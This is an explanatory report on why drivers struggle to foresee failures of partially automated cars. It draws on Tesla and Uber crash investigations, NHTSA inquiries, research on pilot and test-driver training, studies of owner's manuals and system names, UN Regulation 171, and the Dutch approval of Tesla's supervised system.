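The software in McGee's car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave him no audible warning and never used the emergency brakes. Separating what the car detects from the rules for what the driver and the software each control helps explain how this could happen.

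Autopilot was limited to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator, presumably to go faster, so he and the car were each doing part of the driving.

| Accelerator | Who steers | Who controls speed | Does cruise control brake? | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Car | Car, up to 45 mph | Yes | Available |
| Pressed lightly | Car | Driver | No | Disputed in court |
| Released again | Car | Car, returning to the set speed | Yes | Available |

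In the middle row, the car still steers but no longer slows for anything except, possibly, an emergency. Because the wheel continues to turn on its own, the car can still seem to be driving itself. After six seconds in this state, the dashboard displays a message that cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed that message a little over a minute before the crash, and he got no other alert until Autopilot switched itself off. He told police afterwards that he had been using cruise control, although he had been setting the speed with his foot. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have thought the car was still controlling its speed.

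This is the kind of mode confusion that Woods and Sarter found among airline pilots. Teaching drivers to anticipate it is much easier than teaching them to anticipate an error of perception. Engineers wrote the rule and it applies every time, so drivers only need to learn that the car will not slow down for them while their foot is on the accelerator. The displays that helped drivers in simulators would not reveal this problem. A box around the Tahoe would have correctly shown that the software had detected it, and could have reassured a driver who didn't know that the car would not slow down for it.

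Carmakers have a good reason to let the accelerator override automatic braking, since a driver needs to be able to overrule the car quickly when it brakes for nothing. Because of this design, a driver guarding against such phantom braking has to keep a foot near the accelerator but not on it.

A more extreme override preceded a death in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A 2025 Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged was on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. At a junction where the street ends and drivers have to turn right, the car went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicate that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100% and that the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed.

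The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the pedal. If the driver pressed it by mistake, knowing more about the software would not have helped. If the driver wanted to speed up and expected the car to handle the end of the road, the one-sentence rule might have prevented the crash.

Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares the two cases. In both, the driver had a foot on the accelerator, and the car left the road and hit a large, clearly visible object. The article suggests that both cars may have mishandled the end of "drivable space", the area the software classifies as safe to drive on. McGee's car had detected that it was reaching this edge, and Cummings testified that she did not know why it failed to respond to the danger. This is still speculation for the Katy crash, because the NTSB has not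 reported what that car detected.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is investigating a different problem, where the software does something illegal and the driver may not have time to stop it. It opened the inquiry on 7 October 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The inquiry covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. It began with 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints to the agency and the rest were crash reports from Tesla or media stories. The reports include 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

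| What the car reportedly did | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through a red light, or did not stop fully or stay stopped | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter a lane for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one problem, so they appear in more than one row. The red-light complaints also include cases where the car displayed the wrong signal on its screen.

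NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible at all times, but it is asking whether some of the software's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". Some people complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light. Some cars appeared to move into an opposing lane, giving the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. At least some of the cars that crashed at red lights seem to have stopped completely before setting off again.

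By a rough calculation, a driver may have less than two seconds to step in when a car misses a red light. Suppose the car approaches the light at 40 mph, or about 18 metres a second. To stop comfortably (at 3 metres per second squared), it has to start braking about 53 metres before the line. Hard braking takes about 23 metres. The driver can't tell that the car has missed the light until it passes the 53-metre point, and has to be braking hard by the 23-metre point. The car covers the 30 metres between them in about 1.7 seconds. A driver who waits a little longer to see whether the car is just braking late will end up in the junction.

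A driver has slightly more time to react when the car sets off from a standstill. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car takes a little over two seconds to cover the first five metres. That is plenty of time for a driver with a foot over the brake, but the driver may have relaxed because the car seemed to have handled the light correctly.

These failures are partly foreseeable. A driver can make a habit of covering the brake at every red light, without knowing whether the software will fail there, but has no similar cue before the car suddenly crosses a double yellow line on a straight road. Some failures may be tied to particular places, as at Mountain View. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable there. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that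 intersection, so anything local drivers had learned about it may be out of date.

The agency was still gathering evidence on 3 December 2025, when it sent Tesla a formal request for data, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In October 2024, after four crashes, it had opened another inquiry into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, which it upgraded in 2026 to an engineering analysis, a later stage of investigation. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time to respond. Drivers can usually notice fog or glare themselves, so they could learn to take over without waiting for the alert.

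### Successes that nobody records

Investigators rarely learn of a failure that a driver corrected in time. The NTSB found the driver's two earlier corrections at Mountain View only because he later died in a crash there, on 23 March. The timely takeovers that MIT recorded among Tesla owners would not appear in any crash file either. Crash reports therefore can't show how often anticipating a failure prevents a crash, or whether drivers who know about a failure are less likely to crash than those who don't.

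NHTSA's 58 reports also can't establish how often the software fails. They amount to about one for every 50,000 cars, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights those cars approached, or how often a driver braked without reporting it. Complaints are also allegations, and a driver who ran a light has a reason to blame the software.

Investigators can establish what a car did more easily than what its driver expected. The Mountain View driver left a text message, which is rare. McGee described what Autopilot could do after a fatal crash, while a lawsuit was under way. In his emergency call, he said only that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. His later testimony may be accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a statement written before the crash would be.

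Crash investigations also detect distraction more easily than misplaced trust in the car, because a driver who looks straight at an obstacle and expects the car to brake leaves almost no data behind. Experimenters have filmed drivers doing this, and crash investigators could easily mistake it for distraction or slow reactions. A phone appears in both of the well-documented crashes and in the NTSB's investigation of a professional test driver in Tempe, Arizona, but that doesn't show that inattention is the whole problem.

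Investigators also depend on records that the carmaker controls. In 2020 the NTSB complained that carmakers gave limited access to data from driving automation and that no standard specified what the data had to include. The public has even less access. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that redactions in the federal records raise questions about how much the public can learn from them. Knowing that the automation was "engaged" explains little about a crash without the rest of the record. The word applies both to the Mountain View crash, where the car steered itself off course, and to the Katy crash, where the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

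## What trained professionals achieve

Airline pilots and the test drivers of automated cars get far more training in supervising automation than car owners do, so their record gives a rough idea of the most that training can achieve. Flying has become very safe, though training is only one of several reasons. A test driver's job is much closer to an ordinary driver's, and one test driver who knew the system well failed to prevent a fatal crash.

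### How pilots learned to supervise

Airlines first dealt with cockpit automation by adding pages to the manual. The operations manual for the Boeing 727-200 had 342 pages in 1970, a typical one for the Boeing 757 had 1,500 in 1983, and the Airbus A320's now has about 2,700. Casner and Hutchins, who tell this history in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, point out that nobody could be expected to memorize so much.

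Researchers then worked with pilots to find out what was going wrong, and airlines broadened their training. Pilots learned simplified models of the automation, how their own attention drifts when a machine is flying, and how they react to false alarms. Airlines also redefined the role of the pilot who wasn't handling the controls. The "pilot not flying" became the "pilot monitoring" and learned techniques for watching the flight. When pilots first moved to automated aircraft, they had "turn-it-off training" to counter the tendency to trust the automation over their own judgement.

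A 1988 crash shows why technical knowledge was not enough. Any airline pilot knows how to set the wing flaps, but the crew chatted before take-off and forgot to do it. The warning system that should have caught the mistake wasn't working, and 14 people died when the aircraft stalled moments after leaving the ground. Casner and Hutchins use the case to illustrate how pilots came to rely on warnings as their main way of monitoring a flight, although the warnings were only a backup.

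### Did the training make flying safer?

Casner and Hutchins base their case on the timing of the fall in US airline crashes. The crash rate dropped steeply in the 1960s, as airlines adopted radar and jet engines, and then levelled off. New warning systems brought no immediate improvement. Advanced autopilots arrived in 1983 and had spread to about half the fleet by 1996, but the crash rate stayed the same during that time. It approached its present low level only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were building the research on people and automation into their training. Casner and Hutchins add that cockpits changed little in this period and regulations did not change.

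The timing is suggestive, but other things changed too. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a joint safety team with the airlines to look for risks before they caused accidents. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

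Regulations also made better terrain warnings compulsory on turbine-powered aircraft by March 2005. NBAA (2026), the trade association for business aviation, credits this technology with a 98% fall over two decades in accidents where airliners flew into the ground while under control. Training may also have contributed, since a warning only works if pilots respond to it, but the equipment was clearly important.

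Worldwide figures make it even harder to isolate the effect of the training. MIT News' *Study* reports Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's calculations of passenger boardings per death.

| Period | Boardings per death | Fall in risk from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 52% |
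| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 42% |

The risk roughly halved every decade, including the decades in which the US crash rate was flat. These figures count deaths and cover the whole world, so they don't contradict Casner and Hutchins directly. But if the new training had been the main cause, we would expect a clearer break in the trend around 2000. Barnett suggests that technology, extensive training and the work of regulators and investigators all contributed, which seems the most reasonable reading.

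Even if training fully explained pilots' success, drivers could not expect the same benefit from it. Airlines select their pilots, retrain them regularly and put two in the cockpit. Pilots also usually have more time to respond than drivers. Casner and Hutchins accept that drivers are less carefully selected and trained, but don't think this is a reason to leave them untrained.

### What the industry recommends for test drivers

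A company developing a driverless car usually tests it first with a person at the wheel, who has to catch the software's mistakes. The task is essentially the same as supervising a Level 2 car, although the finished car is supposed to need no supervision. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE, published a best practice for these test drivers in November 2019. AVSC (2019) divides the job into two functions, anticipating a failure and controlling the car if one occurs.

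Companies should look for people who are interested in new technology "but not naively confident" in it and who expect it to fail. Candidates must also have at least three years' driving experience, have no serious violations in the past three years, and pass a drug test.

Test drivers begin with ordinary car control, evasive manoeuvres and defensive driving. In the classroom, they learn what each type of sensor does well and badly, and where the software's control and behaviour fall short. On a closed course, they first see how the car behaves in staged situations where trainers know what it will do. Trainers then put the car in situations beyond its abilities or run it with degraded systems, and the test driver must recognize the problem and take over. AVSC calls this fault-injection training and says companies should never do it on public roads.

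This preparation continues after the course. Managers should brief the crew at least once a day on known limitations and on any software changes since its last test. After the trip, the crew tells the engineers what went wrong. Test drivers also have to pass repeat tests on the current version of the hardware and software.

Most car buyers get very little of this.

| | Test driver, under AVSC's guidance | Typical car buyer |
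|---|---|---|
| Selection | Driving record, drug test, interviews about attitude | A driving licence |
| Learning the limits | Classroom lessons, then a closed course | Owner's manual, perhaps a demonstration at the dealership |
| Practice with failures | On a track or in a simulator | Whatever happens on the road |
| After a software update | A briefing before driving | Release notes, if any |
| Keeping attention | Monitoring, no personal phone, a 15-minute break every two hours | Reminders from the car |
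| Second person | Recommended in early testing | A passenger with no assigned role |
| Proof of competence | Written and driving tests, repeated | Usually none for the automation |

AVSC's guidance is voluntary and covers only the testing of Level 4 and 5 systems. It explicitly excludes Level 2, where the supervisor is a customer. It describes what companies in the industry considered good practice and includes no measurements of how many more failures a driver trained this way would catch.

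Stanford CIS's *How Much Training Do You Need to Be a Robocar Test Driver?* reproduces a comment by the ethicist Patrick Lin, who suggested that letting companies vary their training times could help determine how much training ordinary drivers should have. That comparison would have required companies to publish both how long they trained their test drivers and how often those drivers missed a failure.

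### A trained operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and the operator was alone in the car. Most of what is known about the crash comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

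The Uber operator had completed a three-week training programme. It covered the system's limitations and included practice on a closed track with motorized dummies, some of which simulated jaywalking pedestrians. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then worked with a mentor on the local routes. The operator had since driven the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the automation on, and said that jaywalkers were common on these drives. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the automation as a factor in the crash.

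The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | Changed it back to a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
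| 2.6 | Changed it to a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Changed it to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Changed it to a bicycle in the car's path, and recognized an emergency |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross where there was no crosswalk. When it finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the car gave no signal when the delay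 began. After that second, the car could not avoid a collision within the system's braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

The operator couldn't see any of these errors from the driver's seat. The car's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but no boxes around detected objects or planned path that the operator could compare with the road. An attentive operator wouldn't have needed those to see Herzberg, though. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough to see her and that nothing blocked the view. They calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

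The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone placed low in the centre console, and looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of road where the crash later happened. On the second lap, the operator looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

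About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the automation was switching off. The operator took over three seconds later, while the programme was already streaming. The operator could therefore respond quickly to a warning, but missed a failure on the same drive when no warning came in time.

### What the company could have noticed

Uber's rules should have prevented this. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and using a phone while driving was grounds for dismissal. A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. The operator had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

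Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat of Uber's cars to log unusual events. Uber then had the driver log them on the tablet, which the company said allowed it to run more cars. Other developers chose differently; General Motors' Cruise, for example, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A second person could have seen Herzberg, and would also have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

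The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate oversight among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that this is the wrong way round, because so many uneventful laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. The operator's decision to stream a programme for an entire shift on the road was not inevitable, but Green is right that this was not just one person's lapse. Although Uber rarely checked its recordings, it caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

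A single crash can't show how well test drivers usually perform. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents over about 18 months of automated driving. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test car, and in only two did the test car hit something. In one of those two, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The records suggest operators or the software prevented most collisions, but they don't include the failures that operators caught, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

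### When fewer failures make supervision worse

It would be natural to relax supervision as the software improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is a mistake, because people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. What matters for safety is how many failures nobody catches:

uncaught failures per mile = failures per mile × share the supervisor misses

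As a hypothetical example, suppose the software fails once every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of the failures. One failure then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the software until it fails only once every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor has stopped expecting trouble and now misses 20% of the failures. One failure now goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software fails a tenth as often.

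| Software fails once per | Share missed | One uncaught failure per |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 10% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 20% | 50,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 50% | 200,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 100% | 100,000 miles |

When the software becomes ten times better, the software and supervisor together become safer only if the supervisor's miss rate rises less than tenfold. Once the software fails only once every 100,000 miles, the car is at least as safe as it was at the start, even if the supervisor is asleep. Before the software reaches that point, the car can become less safe, because failures are still common enough to cause harm but too rare to keep a person alert. Koopman calls this range the "valley of degraded supervision".

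Whether the valley exists depends on how steeply the miss rate rises, and Koopman's graphs of it use hypothetical data. The NTSB cites a 1982 review by Davies and Parasuraman for the finding that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, describes an experiment closer to driving. People supervising an automated car that sometimes missed pedestrians stayed alert, reacted fast and avoided collisions. When the car braked correctly for every pedestrian until it failed once at the end, most supervisors hit the pedestrian.

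The studies of ordinary drivers described earlier also support the claim that drivers miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. Tesla owners in the MIT study, who met tricky situations often, always responded in time, while more than a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle after a nearly faultless drive. The two results can't be compared directly because the events, the cars and the ways of counting a miss all differed. They don't establish whether drivers would miss 2% or 20% of failures at one failure per 10,000 miles, and the conclusion would reverse between those two rates.

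A developer could measure this by comparing how many failures its test drivers catch with successive versions of the software. This is harder for cars on sale, because nobody at the carmaker records whether the owner noticed a failure. But Koopman and Osyk suggest that their approach could also help analyse highly capable cars that still need a supervising driver. By their reasoning, an owner whose car makes a serious mistake once a year may need more help staying attentive than one whose car makes a mistake every day.

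### What carries over to ordinary drivers

Drivers could learn some of what pilots learned without becoming professionals. Lessons about how attention drifts or when to switch the automation off are short and apply to any make of car. Casner and Hutchins report striking results from teaching pilots the concepts behind cockpit automation instead of just which buttons to press. Drivers who rent or borrow cars might benefit in the same way, though that would need testing.

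Practice with failures is harder to provide because it needs a simulator or a closed track and has to be repeated. AVSC recommends refresher courses for test drivers because they rarely use their failure-handling skills on the road; owners use such skills even less often.

Airlines also learn from failures in a way that doesn't depend on any one pilot's experience. Pilots can report problems without fear of punishment, and the industry pools their reports with other data. This showed that pilots were becoming desensitized to terrain warnings that sounded when there was no danger. The FAA says reports of these false warnings fell after a joint safety team acted on the cause. Carmakers could set up a similar system for drivers.

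Owners mostly don't have the working conditions of professionals. An owner has no co-pilot, no daily briefing and no limit on hours at the wheel. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. Many cars on sale can sound a chime, but no supervisor watches the video. Before the Key Largo crash, McGee had lost the use of the automation so often that an employer would have had good reason to take a test driver with the same record off the road.

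Owners have some advantages over test drivers. They choose when to use the automation, can leave it off on roads where it has failed them, and don't have to drive the same loop all evening to collect data. An owner who uses this freedom well could supervise better than a bored professional. But the Tempe operator had more training than almost any owner will get, knew both the road and the system, and still didn't use that knowledge when a phone was in view and nobody was checking.

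## What drivers are told, and who gets trained

Car owners learn about their car's failure modes from the manual, the system's name, perhaps a salesperson, and the messages on the screen. Regulators now control some of this information, but there is little evidence yet that their rules help drivers foresee failures.

### Warnings in the owner's manual

A warning in a manual helps a driver foresee a failure if it names something the driver can see coming and makes clear what to do about it. The table applies this test to the BMW and Subaru warnings mentioned earlier and to examples Casner and Hutchins found in several cars' manuals.

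| Warning | What a driver can do about it | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not detect a vehicle ahead until it is completely within the lane (BMW) | Brake for a vehicle that is only partly in the lane | Yes |
| The cameras may have difficulty detecting stopped vehicles (Subaru) | Slow down early for queues and parked cars | Yes |
| A function works only above a minimum speed | Check the display after slowing down | Yes, if the driver remembers |
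| The collision warning may not detect pedestrians below a certain height | Brake for children without waiting for the car | Partly |
| Some functions are not available in every region | Nothing, unless the manual names the functions and regions | No |

Nobody can measure a pedestrian from the driver's seat, so "brake for children yourself" would be a better warning than a minimum height.

Even usable warnings rarely include how likely the failure is. Some manuals warn that cruise control may not cope when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. AAA's test cars always coped with sudden braking, but they often hit a car parked half in the lane. An owner who reads warnings about both can't tell which matters more, and after a year of watching the car brake well in traffic, may start to discount all the warnings.

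Messages in the car can also contradict the manual. One Tesla feature recommended Full Self-Driving to drivers who might be drowsy. NHTSA told Tesla that it considered this inconsistent with the company's manuals, which require an attentive driver at all times. The prompt is likely to influence drivers more than the manual does, because it appears just as they are deciding what to do.

### What the minimum list would add

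Casner and Hutchins list 26 short statements as the minimum for driver training. Eleven are about the automation, ten about the driver's own attention and reactions, and five about how the task of driving changes. The manuals they describe mainly cover operating procedures and situations in which a function may not work, so the manuals overlap mostly with the statements about the automation.

The ten statements about the driver include that vigilance drops within about 15 to 20 minutes, that people who look away for a few seconds are bad at noticing what has changed, and that even well-trained people come to rely on alerts.

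The list's point that even the engineers don't know all of the car's limits can't help a driver predict a particular failure. But without it, a driver who has read dozens of warnings may wrongly assume that the car can handle everything those warnings leave out.

One of the 26 statements is that people easily forget details about the car, which is a reason to doubt that drivers would remember all 26. Casner and Hutchins called the list a first attempt and expected others to cut parts of it. They did not test whether drivers who learned the list became better supervisors.

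### How a name changes expectations

Two accurate descriptions of the same car can leave drivers with different expectations. Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, taught 90 drivers about a real system under one of two invented names. One group learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasized what the system could do, and the other learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasized its limits. Drivers in each group got a brochure, a video or an in-person demonstration. The researchers withheld no safety-critical information from either group.

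Immediately after the training, the AutonoDrive group expected more of the system, including in many situations where it would not work. They also expected it to avoid crashes better and were more willing to take risks while using it. Most of these differences remained after everyone had driven the car. The format of the training had less lasting influence. Whether drivers had seen the brochure, the video or the demonstration initially affected their expectations about avoiding collisions, but no longer did after the drive.

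After driving, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group (Butcher, 2020, *Report highlights risk of complacency with ADAS*). But the AutonoDrive group as a whole still expected too much of the system, so a single drive does not reliably correct the impression left by an exaggerated description.

Singer and colleagues changed the system's name and the emphasis of the training together, so we can't tell from their results how much the name alone contributed. That matters for carmakers that rename a system but keep the rest of their marketing. The experiment measured what drivers expected, not whether they later missed a failure.

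### Do drivers use training when it is there?

Most owners neither seek nor receive formal training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) examined what kind of training drivers would choose to use. Researchers asked participants to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a simple 107-mile route and use its partial automation. They provided training materials but did not tell anyone to use them.

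Half the participants could watch a video on the car's central screen while parked. The car offered the other half short interactive lessons at set places along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and the majority appeared to pay attention. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book.

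The lessons probably did well because they required little initiative. A driver had to stop to watch the video and pick up the flip-book to read it, whereas the car offered each lesson on the road. The setting also helped, because the researchers had chosen a route with light traffic and started each lesson on a straight stretch with no merging vehicles. A carmaker would need software that could find such moments on any road.

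The study did not test whether the lessons made drivers better at foreseeing failures. The evidence on that comes from the separate training experiments, in which drivers often learned the software's limits without changing how they drove.

Before the road study, the researchers held four focus groups with owners of partially automated cars. The owners said they had learned mainly by trial and error, in the car or with family and friends, and they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. But in a survey by the insurer State Farm that Casner and Hutchins cite, 52% of drivers said they would prefer to learn about a new car at the dealership. Perhaps drivers like the idea of a dealership lesson more than what they actually get when they pick up the car.

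### Dealers, courses and other people's cars

Driving instructors have a low opinion of what dealers teach. For *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 14 instructors who had taught a course on driver assistance for motoring clubs in Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and Spain. Several said that people bought cars without learning what the systems did or even that the car had them. One trainee believed that the car drove itself in heavy traffic when adaptive cruise control and lane assistance were on, and that he could therefore use social media.

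The course lasted three and a half hours and combined classroom teaching with practice on a track and on the road. All the instructors thought it was effective, but they were judging their own teaching. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether drivers behaved differently afterwards.

The instructors often described trainees gaining confidence. Trainees who had been afraid of the systems saw them work and said they would start using them. The instructors also taught the systems' limits, but a successful demonstration of emergency braking is memorable and could encourage trainees to believe, as McGee did before the Key Largo crash, that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A course can therefore lead people to use automation more without making them better at foreseeing its failures.

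One instructor thought individual training was too expensive for private drivers, and three suggested offering it to companies that provide cars for their staff. Company drivers might be the easiest group to reach, because the employer can pay for the lesson and require it. One German instructor said fleet managers in Germany already have to explain a car's features and safety information when they assign it to an employee.

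Differences between brands make the lessons harder to apply. An instructor who works mostly with BMWs said that Audi drivers were "completely lost" in a BMW at first. Some instructors recommended one-to-one lessons for older trainees in their own cars, but these don't prepare them to drive a rental car.

Borrowing and renting also weaken a carmaker's incentive to teach. Casner and Hutchins compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. When a driver who owns one make borrows another, the second carmaker depends on what the first one taught. Each carmaker would benefit if all of them taught general principles, but each pays only for its own customers' training. In the Mustang study, between 66% and 74% of participants said they would use training in a rental car, depending on the type of training. But they had just spent hours in a study that offered it, and a traveller collecting a car after a late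 flight may be less willing.

Used-car buyers usually don't hear what the dealer told the first owner. Casner and Hutchins put the average age of cars on the road at about 11 years, which means many systems will go through several owners and several software updates before the car is scrapped. A tutorial in the car could reach these drivers if it restarted for each new user and was updated with the software.

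Drivers who teach themselves online face another difficulty, because the same product can differ between countries. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the European and American versions of Tesla's system are not comparable. A driver in Rotterdam who studies American videos of the system's mistakes may prepare for mistakes that the European version doesn't make.

### What the UN regulation requires

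The most detailed rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards for Europe and many other countries. The regulation covers Level 2 systems and came into force on 22 September 2024.

Besides the manual, a carmaker must provide free information that a non-technical reader can understand, for example in a video or on a website. This information must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's abilities and limits, its modes, how to override it and what its messages mean. The carmaker's descriptions of the system must not mislead customers about its limits or level of automation.

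This includes most of what Casner and Hutchins wanted drivers to know about the automation. But the regulation does not require carmakers to tell drivers how attention fades, that some limits are unknown, or that an update may change how the car behaves.

The regulation also requires carmakers to tell the approval authority which of the system's declared limits the car can't detect, and to justify why this is safe. Carmakers must tell drivers about the limits too, but the regulation does not explicitly require them to point out which ones the car can't detect. Those are the limits drivers most need to recognize themselves, because the car won't warn them. Carmakers already have to compile this list for the authority, so publishing it in plain language would take little extra work.

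UNECE's regulation does not require drivers to read any of the material, and UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand it. UNECE also says that safe use requires drivers to understand what the system can do. It suggests that countries could update driver education and reassess existing drivers, or that a common standard could make different carmakers' controls and messages more alike, but the regulation itself does neither.

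### How long a driver may look away

UNECE is much stricter about what the car must do when the driver stops watching. The system has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the latest times at which a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond when the driver looks away.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
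| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop |

Carmakers can alert drivers sooner, but a car that waits the full five seconds at 100 km/h travels about 139 metres before the first request. In the Mountain View crash, the car steered off course 5.9 seconds before it hit the barrier. If the driver had looked away at that moment, a car meeting this standard could have waited until 0.9 seconds before impact to alert him. He had probably been playing a game for much longer, in which case the monitor would have intervened well before the interchange. Such monitoring is better at preventing long periods of inattention than at catching a brief glance away just before a crash.

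Driver monitoring also can't detect what a driver expects. The Volvo employees who watched their car drive into an obstacle would have passed a check that their eyes were on the road. UNECE accepts that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but does not directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

### Tesla's two questions

Tesla requires European drivers to complete a tutorial before they first use its supervised system. The tutorial explains the controls and ends with a quiz, which Stumpf describes in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*. In the first question, drivers select the picture in which the system is active. In the second, they answer whether they are responsible for safe operation while it is active.

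Both questions are relevant, because drivers confuse modes and some believe the car is responsible. But neither covers where the software fails. McGee knew he was responsible, so he would probably have answered the second question correctly despite his mistaken belief about parked cars.

Stumpf says the tutorial helps Tesla meet the UN regulation's aim of educating drivers. The regulation's original text requires carmakers to provide information but does not require a test. In explaining its approval, RDW emphasizes monitoring drivers' eyes and hands and does not mention the quiz.

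The system has only provisional approval, which RDW granted on 10 April 2026. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, the procedure allows technology incompatible with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. Tesla asked for five exemptions, including one from the rule that a car must not begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, while it is warning an inattentive driver. In support, Tesla reported that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, or nearly 13 million, came within seven seconds after a monitoring warning.

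Tesla also says driver education helps make the system safe. The evidence it published for the exemptions includes eight studies on matters such as collisions, fatigue and speed, but none measures the effect of this education.

After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW reported in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about the early months, but it averages only about 600 kilometres per car, too little for most drivers to encounter a rare failure or become less attentive through long use. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one relevant incident every 8 million kilometres. The figure also can't show whether the tutorial helped, because there was no comparison group that had skipped it.

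In November 2026, RDW approved the name Tesla Assisted Driving for the car's display, its manual and all other information for drivers. The new name is closer to "DriveAssist" than to "AutonoDrive", so Singer and colleagues' results give some reason to expect it will help. RDW also approved a lower cap on how far the car may exceed the speed limit, 10% instead of 50%, according to Afonso (2026), *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*.

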